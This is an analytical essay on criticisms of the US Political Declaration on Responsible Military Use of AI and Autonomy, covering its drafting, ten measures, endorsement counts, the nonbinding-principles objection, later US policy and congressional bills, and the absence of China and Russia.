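# Criticisms of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy

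## What the Declaration says and how it came about

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the Declaration) is a two-page statement of how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States proposed it alone on 16 February 2023 and issued a revised version that November with the support of other governments. It contains ten measures, on matters such as legal review and software testing, and six commitments about carrying them out. It creates no obligations under international law, so a government that breaks its commitments faces political consequences at most. Critics object that the Declaration is nonbinding, that China and Russia have not endorsed it, that the revision removed a clause on nuclear weapons, and that the project draws effort away from a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select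 and attack targets without further human action once activated.

### Declarations and treaties

A treaty binds the states that join it. A government signs, the state ratifies under its own constitutional rules, and from then on a breach violates international law. A political declaration requires no ratification and is not legally binding. To endorse one, a government only has to announce its support publicly. The governments that have done so for the Declaration are called its endorsing states.

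Political declarations are familiar in humanitarian diplomacy. The Safe Schools Declaration opened for endorsement in Oslo in May 2015 and had the support of 123 states by February 2026. In November 2022, 83 states endorsed a declaration on bombing and shelling in towns and cities. INEW's *Political Declaration on the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2024), a guide from a network of non-governmental organizations, describes it as an international political commitment.

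The Declaration is nonbinding, but military AI is still subject to international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which binds every state whether or not it has endorsed the Declaration. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that the Declaration neither adds to those obligations nor changes them. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the text, while Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not. They say they wrote the commentary to promote the Declaration, so it is a good guide to what the drafters meant but a poor source on the Declaration's weaknesses.

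### From Pentagon policy to an international text

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for years before the United States proposed the Declaration, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The members of this UN-backed treaty of 1981 decide by consensus, so a single state can block a result. In December 2016 they agreed to create a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 is to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the outcome should be a treaty.

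The Declaration's wording comes largely from the Pentagon's own rules. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, which an advisory body, the Defense Innovation Board, had spent 15 months drafting. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that a system has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department tests it within those uses. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The Declaration repeats both ideas in nearly the same words. Before the Declaration, NATO had also adopted much of the language in its own principles of October 2021.

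The second source is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The department first issued it in November 2012 and updated it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the launch of the Declaration. Under the directive, designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the directive exempts some types. The Declaration asks other governments to adopt some of the practices in this internal Pentagon instruction, without prescribing the procedure.

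The United States launched the Declaration in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organized. REAIM is a separate series of summits with its own nonbinding documents. Representatives of 57 governments, including China's, agreed on a call to action in The Hague, and 63 countries adopted a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only about a third of the countries attending signed the final declaration. The United States did not sign it (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026).

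Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins presented the Declaration in The Hague. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she said, according to Reuters (2023). No other state had endorsed it that day. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), which the American Society of International Law published more than eight months later, on 30 October, notes that the United States had not yet announced any endorsements.

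Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, explain that limited support for the February text led to revisions meant to attract more. The February text had twelve practices, and the November text has ten measures. The revisions dropped the nuclear clause and moved the one on continued discussion among states into the list of commitments.

The November text also differs from the February text in two smaller ways. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces passages of the February text, under which states were to discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI. The November text does not mention exports. The February text also called on states to design their systems so that people could disengage or deactivate them, while the November text gives deactivation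 as one example of an appropriate safeguard.

Accounts of who wrote the Declaration differ a little. *Rules of Engagement*, a University of Pennsylvania profile, credits the political scientist Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense. Steene and Jenks credit many people in the Defense and State Departments, as well as allies and partners. Both accounts may well be right, since one person can draft a text that many others then rework.

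### The ten measures

The measures run from A to J, and each begins with the words "States should".

Measures A, B and C concern law and oversight. Under A, states should make sure their military organizations adopt and implement the principles, so that endorsement involves more than the foreign ministry. Under B, they should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI consistent with their respective obligations under international law, which differ because states have joined different treaties. Legal reviews are an example of such steps, not a requirement; Steene and Jenks mention training and procedures for reporting violations as others that would count. Under B, states should also consider how AI could help them protect civilians.

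Under measure C, senior officials oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications", including weapons. The commentary cites the reviews under Directive 3000.09 as a model and notes that C covers development and deployment but not use, which falls under other measures. The drafting is slightly careless, since C refers to "such weapon systems" although nothing earlier in the text mentions a weapon.

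Under Measure E, relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care" at every stage. Under Measure G, people who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand what it can and cannot do. This training is partly meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. For example, an officer who knows that a target-recognition program performs badly in fog has reason to doubt it on a foggy morning.

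Design and testing take up four measures:

- **D** asks for proactive steps to minimize unintended bias. The qualifier is deliberate. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that helps to select people for promotion, which an army might purposely tilt towards candidates with language skills. The text has "minimize" because the drafters thought that nobody could eliminate such bias entirely.
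- **F** asks that a state's own defense personnel be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind a system. The commentary is explicit that this gives no access to anyone outside the defense establishment.
- **H** asks that each system have explicit, well-defined uses and that engineers design it for them.
- **I** asks for "appropriate and rigorous" testing within those uses and over the whole life of the system. If a system goes on learning after deployment, states should monitor it to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded.

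Measures H and I work together because nobody can properly test a system whose purpose is vague. The commentary's interpretation is that testing should be more rigorous when a failure could do more damage, so a payroll program would need less rigorous testing than a missile.

Under the last measure, J, states should put in place appropriate safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect and respond to unintended consequences, for example by deactivating a system that does not behave as intended. Steene and Jenks give an example in which the machine is itself the safeguard. Automatic monitoring on a space-launch vehicle can trigger self-destruction faster than a human controller could.

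### The six commitments

After the measures the verb changes. What states "should" do gives way to six things that "the endorsing States will" do:

1. Implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI.
2. Make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it.
3. Support other appropriate efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful.
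4. Continue discussions among themselves.
5. Promote the measures in practice, and refine them or add new ones.
6. Engage the rest of the international community, including in other forums, "without prejudice" to related discussions there.

The text sets no deadline for any of these commitments and creates no body to receive reports. Each state decides what information is appropriate to release. The fourth commitment has led to at least one formal meeting, in March 2024, where endorsing states planned three working groups.

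### What the text covers

The Declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", a broad term that covers weapons, software that advises commanders, programs that combine intelligence data, and systems for accounting, recruitment and payroll. Steene and Jenks insist that the term is not a euphemism for autonomous weapons.

The Declaration defines its terms loosely. It says artificial intelligence "may be understood" as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. It describes autonomy as a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation. It acknowledges that people interpret both concepts differently and does not try to resolve those differences.

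The Declaration does not define autonomous weapons or any other class of weapon, and it prohibits none. No measure requires a human to approve individual attacks. The nearest passage is in the preamble, which calls for accountability in the use of military AI, including through "a responsible human chain of command and control". A state could therefore endorse the Declaration and still build any weapon that existing law allows, provided it tested the weapon, trained the operators and supervised the program as the measures recommend. This is because the text is meant to describe good practice across a whole technology. The Geneva talks have a narrower subject, and the definition of an autonomous weapon has been among the hardest points to agree on there.

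### How many states have endorsed it

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements in London on 1 November 2023. Published counts of the endorsers vary, partly because some include the United States and others don't. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists 31 states besides the United States, or 32 with it, which is also the figure in the commentary by Steene and Jenks. Another White House release from the same day, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, gives the number joining as only 30. The count of 31 is safer because it comes with the states' names. The revised text is dated 9 November in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, so the first endorsers had presumably seen the new wording in advance.

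Forty-six states, including the United States, had endorsed the Declaration when they formally began implementing it on 13 November. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists the other 45, which include most of NATO, along with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, a Pentagon news story by Vergun dated 22 November, gives the number as 47 but does not make clear whether that includes the United States.

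Growth then slowed. The Declaration had 54 endorsing states when they held their first plenary meeting in Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Participants came from 60 countries, so a few governments evidently attended without having endorsed. Penn reports that the State Department's website listed 58 endorsing states by 27 November 2024, with Ukraine and Israel among those added in the previous year. Palayer and Bruun give the same number for the end of December. It is unclear from either source whether the 58 include the United States, so the number of other governments is 57 or 58. No later official count appears to be public, and the figure is now two years old.

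## The objection that nonbinding principles cannot restrain anyone

### Klare's argument

On the day the United States launched the Declaration, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, called its principles "comprehensive and commendable" and argued that any state could ignore them. Klare's reasoning, in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), has four steps:

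1. The Declaration consists of principles, which are not formal rules or regulations.
2. Because they are not rules, nobody can readily enforce them.
3. A state can therefore endorse the Declaration and claim to abide by it, whatever the state actually does.
4. So any state, including the United States, can violate the principles "with impunity".

US officials accept the first step, and the second is hard to dispute. The argument is weakest where it moves from poor enforcement to impunity. That move needs a premise Klare left unstated, that a government faces no consequences for breaking a promise unless somebody can formally enforce it. This premise is too strong. Treaties have no police force to enforce them either, and governments keep many nonbinding promises because they don't want to annoy allies or embarrass themselves at home, or because their own armed forces wanted to do what was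 promised anyway.

A more modest version of the objection still holds. Any consequences of breaking the Declaration are probably too small to stop a government that sees a real military advantage in doing so. How much this matters depends on the use. An army at war may gain a good deal by fielding a weapon six months early, while no army gains much by testing its payroll software badly. Klare was mainly worried about autonomous weapons, where the temptation to break the Declaration is greatest.

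### Legal force, verification and wording

The Declaration has no legal force, no means of verification and very loose wording. Critics often treat these as a single fault, but each would need a different remedy.

When a state breaks a treaty, the states it injures may demand that it stop and make reparation. The Declaration is not legally binding, so a state that breaks it has no legal duty under it to do either.

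The Declaration provides for no inspections or complaint procedure that could reveal whether a state is complying. Measure F provides for audits only by a state's own defense personnel, so a state could follow it fully without showing anything to its own parliament, let alone to a foreign government. This lack of verification is a separate problem from the Declaration being nonbinding. The Vienna Document, a nonbinding European agreement on military transparency, provides for inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty, has no inspectors.

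Whether a state has breached the Declaration depends on how its measures and commitments are worded. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures and three of the six commitments. Since the Declaration does not assign anyone else to decide what is appropriate, each state decides for itself.

Turning the Declaration into a treaty without changing its wording would fix only its lack of legal force. A government could still call its testing appropriate and keep the records secret.

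### A poorly tested targeting aid

Suppose an endorsing state fields software that scans drone video and ranks vehicles by how likely they are to be military targets. Engineers tested it for two weeks on footage of open desert, but the army uses it over a crowded town, where it classifies a minibus as a troop carrier. An officer with an hour's training on the software approves a strike that kills eleven civilians.

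Under the Declaration, the state has clearly fallen short on training (measure G) and almost certainly on testing (measure I). Other endorsing states could criticize it in public, raise the matter at a meeting or stop sharing technology with it, but they could not demand the test records. If the government replied that it had considered two weeks appropriate in wartime, no one would have the authority to rule otherwise.

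International humanitarian law gives other states more grounds for action. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions to verify their targets and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Other governments could hold the state responsible for a violation and demand an investigation, and a court with jurisdiction could try individuals for war crimes. But the law mainly judges the attack, not the months of engineering before it. Civilian deaths alone do not prove a violation, and a war-crimes conviction generally requires intent or knowledge, which an officer misled by bad software may not have had. Many states also have a duty to review the legality of new weapons under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but the United States has not joined that treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers software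 that only advises.

This is where the Declaration has something to add, since its measures on testing and training apply before anyone has fired.

No treaty imposes reporting duties for military AI, but the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines is a possible model. Its members file annual reports, can ask one another to clarify doubtful conduct and can collectively send a fact-finding mission. Under a similar AI treaty, the state in the example would have had to report how it tested its targeting software. A missing or false report would itself have been a breach, possibly years before the strike. Compliance would be much harder to verify than under the landmine convention, though, because inspectors can count destroyed mines but would struggle to judge from outside whether secret software had been tested enough. The treaty would also bind only the states that joined it.

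### The case for a nonbinding text

Steene and Jenks defend the qualifiers as necessary in a text that covers everything from payroll to missiles. Any fixed amount of testing would be far too strict for payroll or far too lax for missiles. Their rule that testing should become stricter as the possible damage grows also makes "appropriate" more specific than critics usually allow. On that reading, two weeks of testing in the desert is indefensible for a targeting aid, whatever the government says. Binding law also relies on flexible terms, such as the "feasible" precautions that an attacker must take.

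This is a good answer to the charge that the words are empty, but a weaker one to the worry about who applies them. Courts, military manuals and decades of argument have given "feasible" some settled content, whereas the scale for "appropriate" comes from a commentary that no endorsing state has to follow. To explain "appropriate care", the commentary cites a 2022 Pentagon strategy under which staff should consider risks from the start of a project while still enabling development at the pace the department needs. Even this sympathetic reading therefore leaves room for a government to accept less care in exchange for speed.

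Steene and Jenks call the Declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step", after which endorsing states would share practices and lessons and so develop stronger norms. Klare criticizes the Declaration as a finished instrument, and the objection would be much weaker if these later steps had followed.

Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, made a related case after the endorsing states first met in March 2024. She said in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* that it was important to both departments "that this is not just a piece of paper". The purpose was to build states' ability to meet the standards. Klare's argument concerns governments that are unwilling to comply, but many defense ministries may not know how to test a machine-learning system, and the threat of punishment would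 not teach them. A working meeting with experienced testers could help those ministries more than a tribunal would.

Defenders can also point out that the declaration needed no ratification, so more than 50 governments were able to join within about a year. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that they came from Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania as well as Europe, and that some were not US allies. CNAS concedes that the declaration is not a detailed framework, but considers it a blueprint for a growing consensus. If armies adopt common habits of testing and training while the technology is new, those habits may last.

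It is plausible that the Declaration influences governments despite being nonbinding, but the number of endorsements is poor evidence for this. Governments joined quickly largely because the Declaration required so little of them, which is also Klare's complaint. A defense ministry that changed its testing or training because its government had endorsed the Declaration would be better evidence, but public examples are hard to find.

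### The 2024 plenary and its working groups

The March 2024 meeting was the most serious attempt to supply the missing practice. Akin Gump counts 161 participants. According to Breaking Defense, 46 of the endorsing governments attended, including the United States, along with 14 observer countries. The agenda drew heavily on Pentagon work, including an online "Responsible AI Toolkit" meant to help officials turn general principles into tests and measurements. The delegates divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups:

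| Working group | Led by | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses (H), testing (I), safeguards against failure (J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care (E), transparent and auditable methods (F), training (G) |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews (B), senior oversight (C), unintended bias (D) |

The remaining measure, A, is the general instruction to adopt and implement the others. Austria's role shows that at least one critic of voluntary principles thought these worth some effort, since Austria also leads the campaign for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

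The groups were to work for about a year and report to a second plenary in 2025. There appears to be no public record that this plenary met or that any of the groups published results. A UN Web TV notice for an undated side event does describe expert exchanges, shared best practices and capacity-building among endorsing states. But by February 2026 even Horowitz, who helped draft the Declaration, and Kahn were referring in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* to capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration and suggesting that the REAIM summits absorb some of it.

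The silence does not prove that the groups achieved nothing. Mallory Stewart, then assistant secretary of state for arms control, described the Declaration as a place where governments could talk frankly with each other about their difficulties, and Breaking Defense adds that they did so behind closed doors. Privacy may well have made the talks more useful, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Mortelmans's claim, and the public record since 2024 gives them little reason to accept it.

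### The United States after January 2025

Klare included the United States among the states that could endorse the principles and then disregard them. The change of administration in January 2025 tested this concern, because no law required the new president to keep the commitment he inherited.

Washington appears to have ignored the Declaration, neither withdrawing from it nor publicly reaffirming it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June and which covers AI in national security, does not mention the Declaration, though it was the clearest opportunity to do so. It directs the State Department to engage allies over threats from foreign AI, but not over common standards for their own forces. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin record that the administration had already voted against both UN General Assembly resolutions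 of December 2025 on military AI and autonomous weapons. It also did not endorse the 2026 REAIM document. In November 2026 Washington still preferred voluntary guidelines to a treaty, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026).

Yet the memorandum contains much of the Declaration's substance. It requires agencies to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. "Controllability" includes the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to measure J. The memorandum also requires testing and a training curriculum that covers the limitations of AI, and it holds commanders accountable. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline.

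The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the directive as a break with "ideological mandates" in the Biden memorandum it replaced. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Horowitz instead finds more continuity than change, although he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry the policy out. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, identifies a difference more relevant to this objection, which is that the Biden administration pressed for shared international norms, while the new approach relies on testing and assurance inside the government.

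The practices outlived the administration that promoted them abroad, which could reassure the Declaration's defenders. But its measures came from existing Pentagon policy, some of it from Trump's first term, and that policy would probably have survived without the Declaration.

#### Hegseth and measure D

The sharpest apparent conflict came in January 2026, in a speech by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. (The administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War.) Hegseth said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law.

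Steene and Jenks trace measure D, on unintended bias, directly to the Pentagon's "Equitable" principle, which commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". So Hegseth rejected by name the principle that measure D comes from.

However, the two positions do not conflict on substance. Hegseth was attacking what he called "social justice infusions", while the Pentagon's definition of "Equitable" concerns unintended errors, not equal outcomes. A program that mistakes farmers in one region for fighters because of their clothing has an unintended bias and is not objectively truthful, so it would need correcting under Hegseth's new standard too.

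The danger is that staff might interpret the speech as a reason to avoid examining race, national origin, religion and sex, for fear of seeming to promote "equitable AI". Steene and Jenks list all four among the possible sources of unintended bias. If the Pentagon stopped checking for such bias, it would be acting against measure D, but the speech alone does not show that it has stopped.

Hegseth's remarks on testing are harder to reconcile with the Declaration. He listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where the department was "blowing up" barriers, and announced a team with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. This could mean faster testing rather than less of it, and the June memorandum does call for rigorous testing. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would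 also cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. Klare's argument looks strong here, because Measure I is not a statutory requirement and an official who wants more testing cannot use it to block a waiver.

### Binding rules through Congress

Congress could give the Declaration's principles the legal force they lack, at least in the United States. Several members, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in mid-2026. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted provisions based on the most important bill, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, into the committee's draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027.

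The committee also took much from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, describe Kelly's provision as a way to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. The provision is not meant to stop autonomous weapons, which the committee largely endorses. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

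The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09. This would put the loosely defined word "appropriate" into binding law, but the draft adds specific requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to establish that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and a repository would collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting.

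If the United States had fielded the faulty targeting aid under such a law, investigators should have had records of why the software ranked the minibus as it did, and the testing office should have noticed that two weeks of desert footage did not prepare the software for use in a town. Congress could have demanded an explanation, but the law would not have given foreign governments that right or required anything of other endorsing states. Even within the United States, the law would work only if the executive branch respected it, and Horowitz notes a growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets.

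None of this appears to be law yet. The House and Senate committees approved their versions of the defense bill in June 2026, by 44 votes to 12 and 18 to 9 respectively, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still using the Senate committee's text. Both chambers must pass the same bill before it goes to the president, and they could change or drop the AI provisions before then. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging legislators to include robust limits in the final bill.

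## The absence of China and Russia and the dropped nuclear clause

Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the Declaration, and even if Congress wrote all ten measures into American law, that law would not apply to their armed forces. Critics object that the Declaration therefore misses the states most able to do harm with military AI, and that the United States dropped the clause on nuclear weapons to win the endorsements it did get. These objections are in tension, because a stricter text would probably have attracted fewer governments, while a looser one commits them to less.

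### Agreement among the like-minded

In a March 2024 article that otherwise welcomed the Declaration, Michael Depp of CNAS argued that an agreement among governments that already think alike "does little to change behavior". Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, had raised the same worry at the launch. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* quotes Kahn's hope for support from countries beyond NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, "especially those working on the cutting edge of AI development". No country except the United States fits that description better than China.

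Michael Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, replied to the objection in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS. He said that the endorsing states, 51 at the time, were "not just the usual suspects", that safe and predictable systems are in everybody's interest, and that he hoped every country would join.

The number and variety of endorsing states don't answer the objection, since an endorsement from Malawi doesn't make up for China's absence. A better reply is that self-interest gives Russia reason to test its missiles whether or not it endorses the declaration, because an unreliable missile endangers the army that fires it.

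Testing takes time, and a government may fear that a rival will use that time to get ahead. Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans called this a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones restrained. If China fielded a new drone swarm after three months of testing, a Pentagon official who wanted a full year would have a hard time defending the longer schedule. China's absence could therefore weaken the Declaration even among the states that endorsed it.

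The 1997 landmine convention is evidence for both sides. It gained more than 150 members without the United States, China or Russia, so a norm can spread widely without the great powers. But the United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (December 2025) mentions reports that several countries intended to withdraw. They included Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia and no longer wanted to give up a weapon that Russia kept.

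Shared standards can be useful to allies whatever China does. Depp points out that the United States may want to base autonomous systems in countries such as the Philippines, and that allied forces will find it hard to operate together if one considers another's systems unsafe. For the same reason, Depp wanted the United States to concentrate on undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, and on Norway, a NATO member that had not yet endorsed the Declaration.

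### Chinese and Russian objections

Some websites wrongly list China among the states endorsing the Declaration. China supported the call to action at the REAIM summit where the United States launched the Declaration, as *New Rules for Military AI* records, but Russia did not. Ukraine supported both documents and lists them separately in a submission to the UN. In November 2023, Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* described China as "notably absent". There is no sign that China has joined since.

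Neither China nor Russia seems to have publicly explained why it stayed out of the Declaration, but their general statements on military AI give a fair idea of their reasons.

In a paper for UN consultations in June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) condemns "formats with limited membership" as destructive. It objects that a narrow circle of states writes the standards and then presents them to everyone else as "ready-made solutions". The paper names the REAIM summits, not the Declaration, but the description fits the Declaration at least as well, since the United States wrote the first version and proposed it alone. Russia also argues that "responsible" use is not a legal category and that nobody has settled who decides which uses are responsible, or by what criteria. It suspects that the leading countries would use the label to restrict others while keeping their own freedom of action.

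It is fair to ask who decides, and Western critics also ask who decides what counts as "appropriate". They usually want firmer rules as a result, while Russia does not. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Russia's representative at the June meeting adamantly opposed any binding measures. Russia would rather keep the subject in the Group of Governmental Experts, where it can block a result.

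Russia's position is closer to the Declaration than its rhetoric suggests. In a 2025 submission, Russia recommended testing systems at every stage of their life, training operators, and giving operators a way to abort a mission. These recommendations roughly match the Declaration's measures I, G and J. Russia seems to object mainly to the label and to the states promoting it.

China's tone is softer. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for human control of weapons, risk-based testing, and better training. It also urges major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and supports a leading role for the UN and "inclusive platforms". It does not mention the Declaration.

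A commentary by Jin Liang in the state-run *Beijing Daily* is franker, although it concerns the 2026 REAIM document and is not an official statement. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Jin argued that vague principles of responsible use could lock in the West's technological lead, and that China, which is catching up, needs room to develop and deploy its own systems. Analysts quoted by Wang in 2023 had similarly concluded that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options.

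US officials answer that the Declaration is open to all. Any government can endorse it, but one that joins now would accept a text that others had negotiated. It could still take part in refining the measures. The United States did rewrite the February text to win support, so a government that disliked the wording had a chance to bargain, though there is no public evidence that China or Russia tried.

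### The A Coruña summit

In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse the outcome document of the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it. Support had been much wider at the first two summits.

Much of the new document resembled the Declaration, including its provisions on testing, training, clear chains of command and human responsibility for weapons. It also encouraged states to share information about their national oversight where security allowed. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, according to Dawn. Delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe. Horowitz and Kahn put more weight on this second explanation, arguing that countries unsure of their standing with Washington hesitate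 to sign principles that a great power might oppose.

Jin argues that the United States refused because it prefers to write rules in a small circle of allies. This might describe the Declaration, but it doesn't fit A Coruña well, because there the United States rejected a document from a process that its own partners had started and hosted.

Horowitz and Kahn now advise middle powers to continue with REAIM regardless of how much the United States and China take part. They accept that this makes a broad consensus less likely. They argue that armies are adopting AI anyway and that many need practical help, which they can get from each other. This is a good case for cooperation among willing states, but it does not solve the problem of rivals.

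Four months later, Klare reports, the United States also did not attend the first UN meeting devoted to military AI. Russia took part, and disarmament ambassador Shen Jian presented China's proposals there, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

### The nuclear clause

Under the February text, states were to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ...". The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this a "cardinal proposal" of the new document. The word "nuclear" does not appear in the November text.

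The February clause applied to the steps that inform a launch decision as well as to the launch order itself. Suppose software combines radar and satellite data and reports incoming missiles, and a president has a few minutes to respond. The president still makes the decision, but if nobody has checked the warning, no human controlled the step that informed that decision.

Depp says the clause was dropped because many signatories thought that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would make the weapons seem legitimate. This explanation is plausible. Austria, which later led one of the Declaration's working groups, belongs to the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, and its diplomats would not want to imply that any use of them is acceptable. But Depp names no government that objected and gives no source.

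There appears to be no official explanation for the removal of the nuclear clause. Steene and Jenks go through the November text paragraph by paragraph without mentioning the dropped clause. In the CSIS interview, Horowitz invited all nuclear-armed states to commit to human control, but did not explain why the Declaration no longer contained that commitment.

In September 2024, less than a year after the deletion, more than 60 governments adopted the REAIM blueprint in Seoul, which contained almost the same words about nuclear weapons. Either the reluctance was less widespread than Depp suggests, or diplomats had found a way around it. A UN resolution of December 2025 shows one possible way. Its demand for human control applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", so a government can support the limit while still rejecting the weapons. Similar wording might have kept the clause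 in the declaration in 2023.

### Other changes to the text

The November text also omits the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The February version included it in the appropriate care that personnel were to exercise, but Measure E now refers only to appropriate care.

Dropping the phrase was a loss, though probably a small one. Horowitz told CSIS that Directive 3000.09, the source of the phrase, does not prohibit any system, so the phrase never meant that a person must approve each attack. Measure G still mentions "context-informed judgments", but only as something training should enable. Under the February text, critics could have asked a government how much human judgment a particular weapon left to its operators. They now have less text to base that question on. Steene and Jenks don't explain this change either. Some governments may have thought the phrase too weak, since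 many prefer "meaningful human control", but this is a guess.

The February wording in Inside Unmanned Systems differs from the U.S. State Department's November text in several smaller ways:

| Subject | February text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | "Effective" steps so that states use AI only in line with their obligations | "Appropriate" steps, without the word "only" |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence uses | Omits "all", but oversight should be effective and appropriate |
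| Principles for military AI | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement the Declaration's own |
| Audits | Methods and data should be auditable, with no auditor specified | Also transparent, but only to the state's own defense personnel |
| Systems that keep learning | A monitoring process | Monitoring as one example of a suitable process |
| Training | Covers capabilities and limitations | Also aims to reduce automation bias |

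The mention of automation bias and the request that states consider how AI could protect civilians are useful additions. Depp regarded every change except the nuclear deletion as either an improvement or very minor. That seems too generous, because the new wording generally leaves more to each government's discretion. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures, up from four of the twelve February practices.

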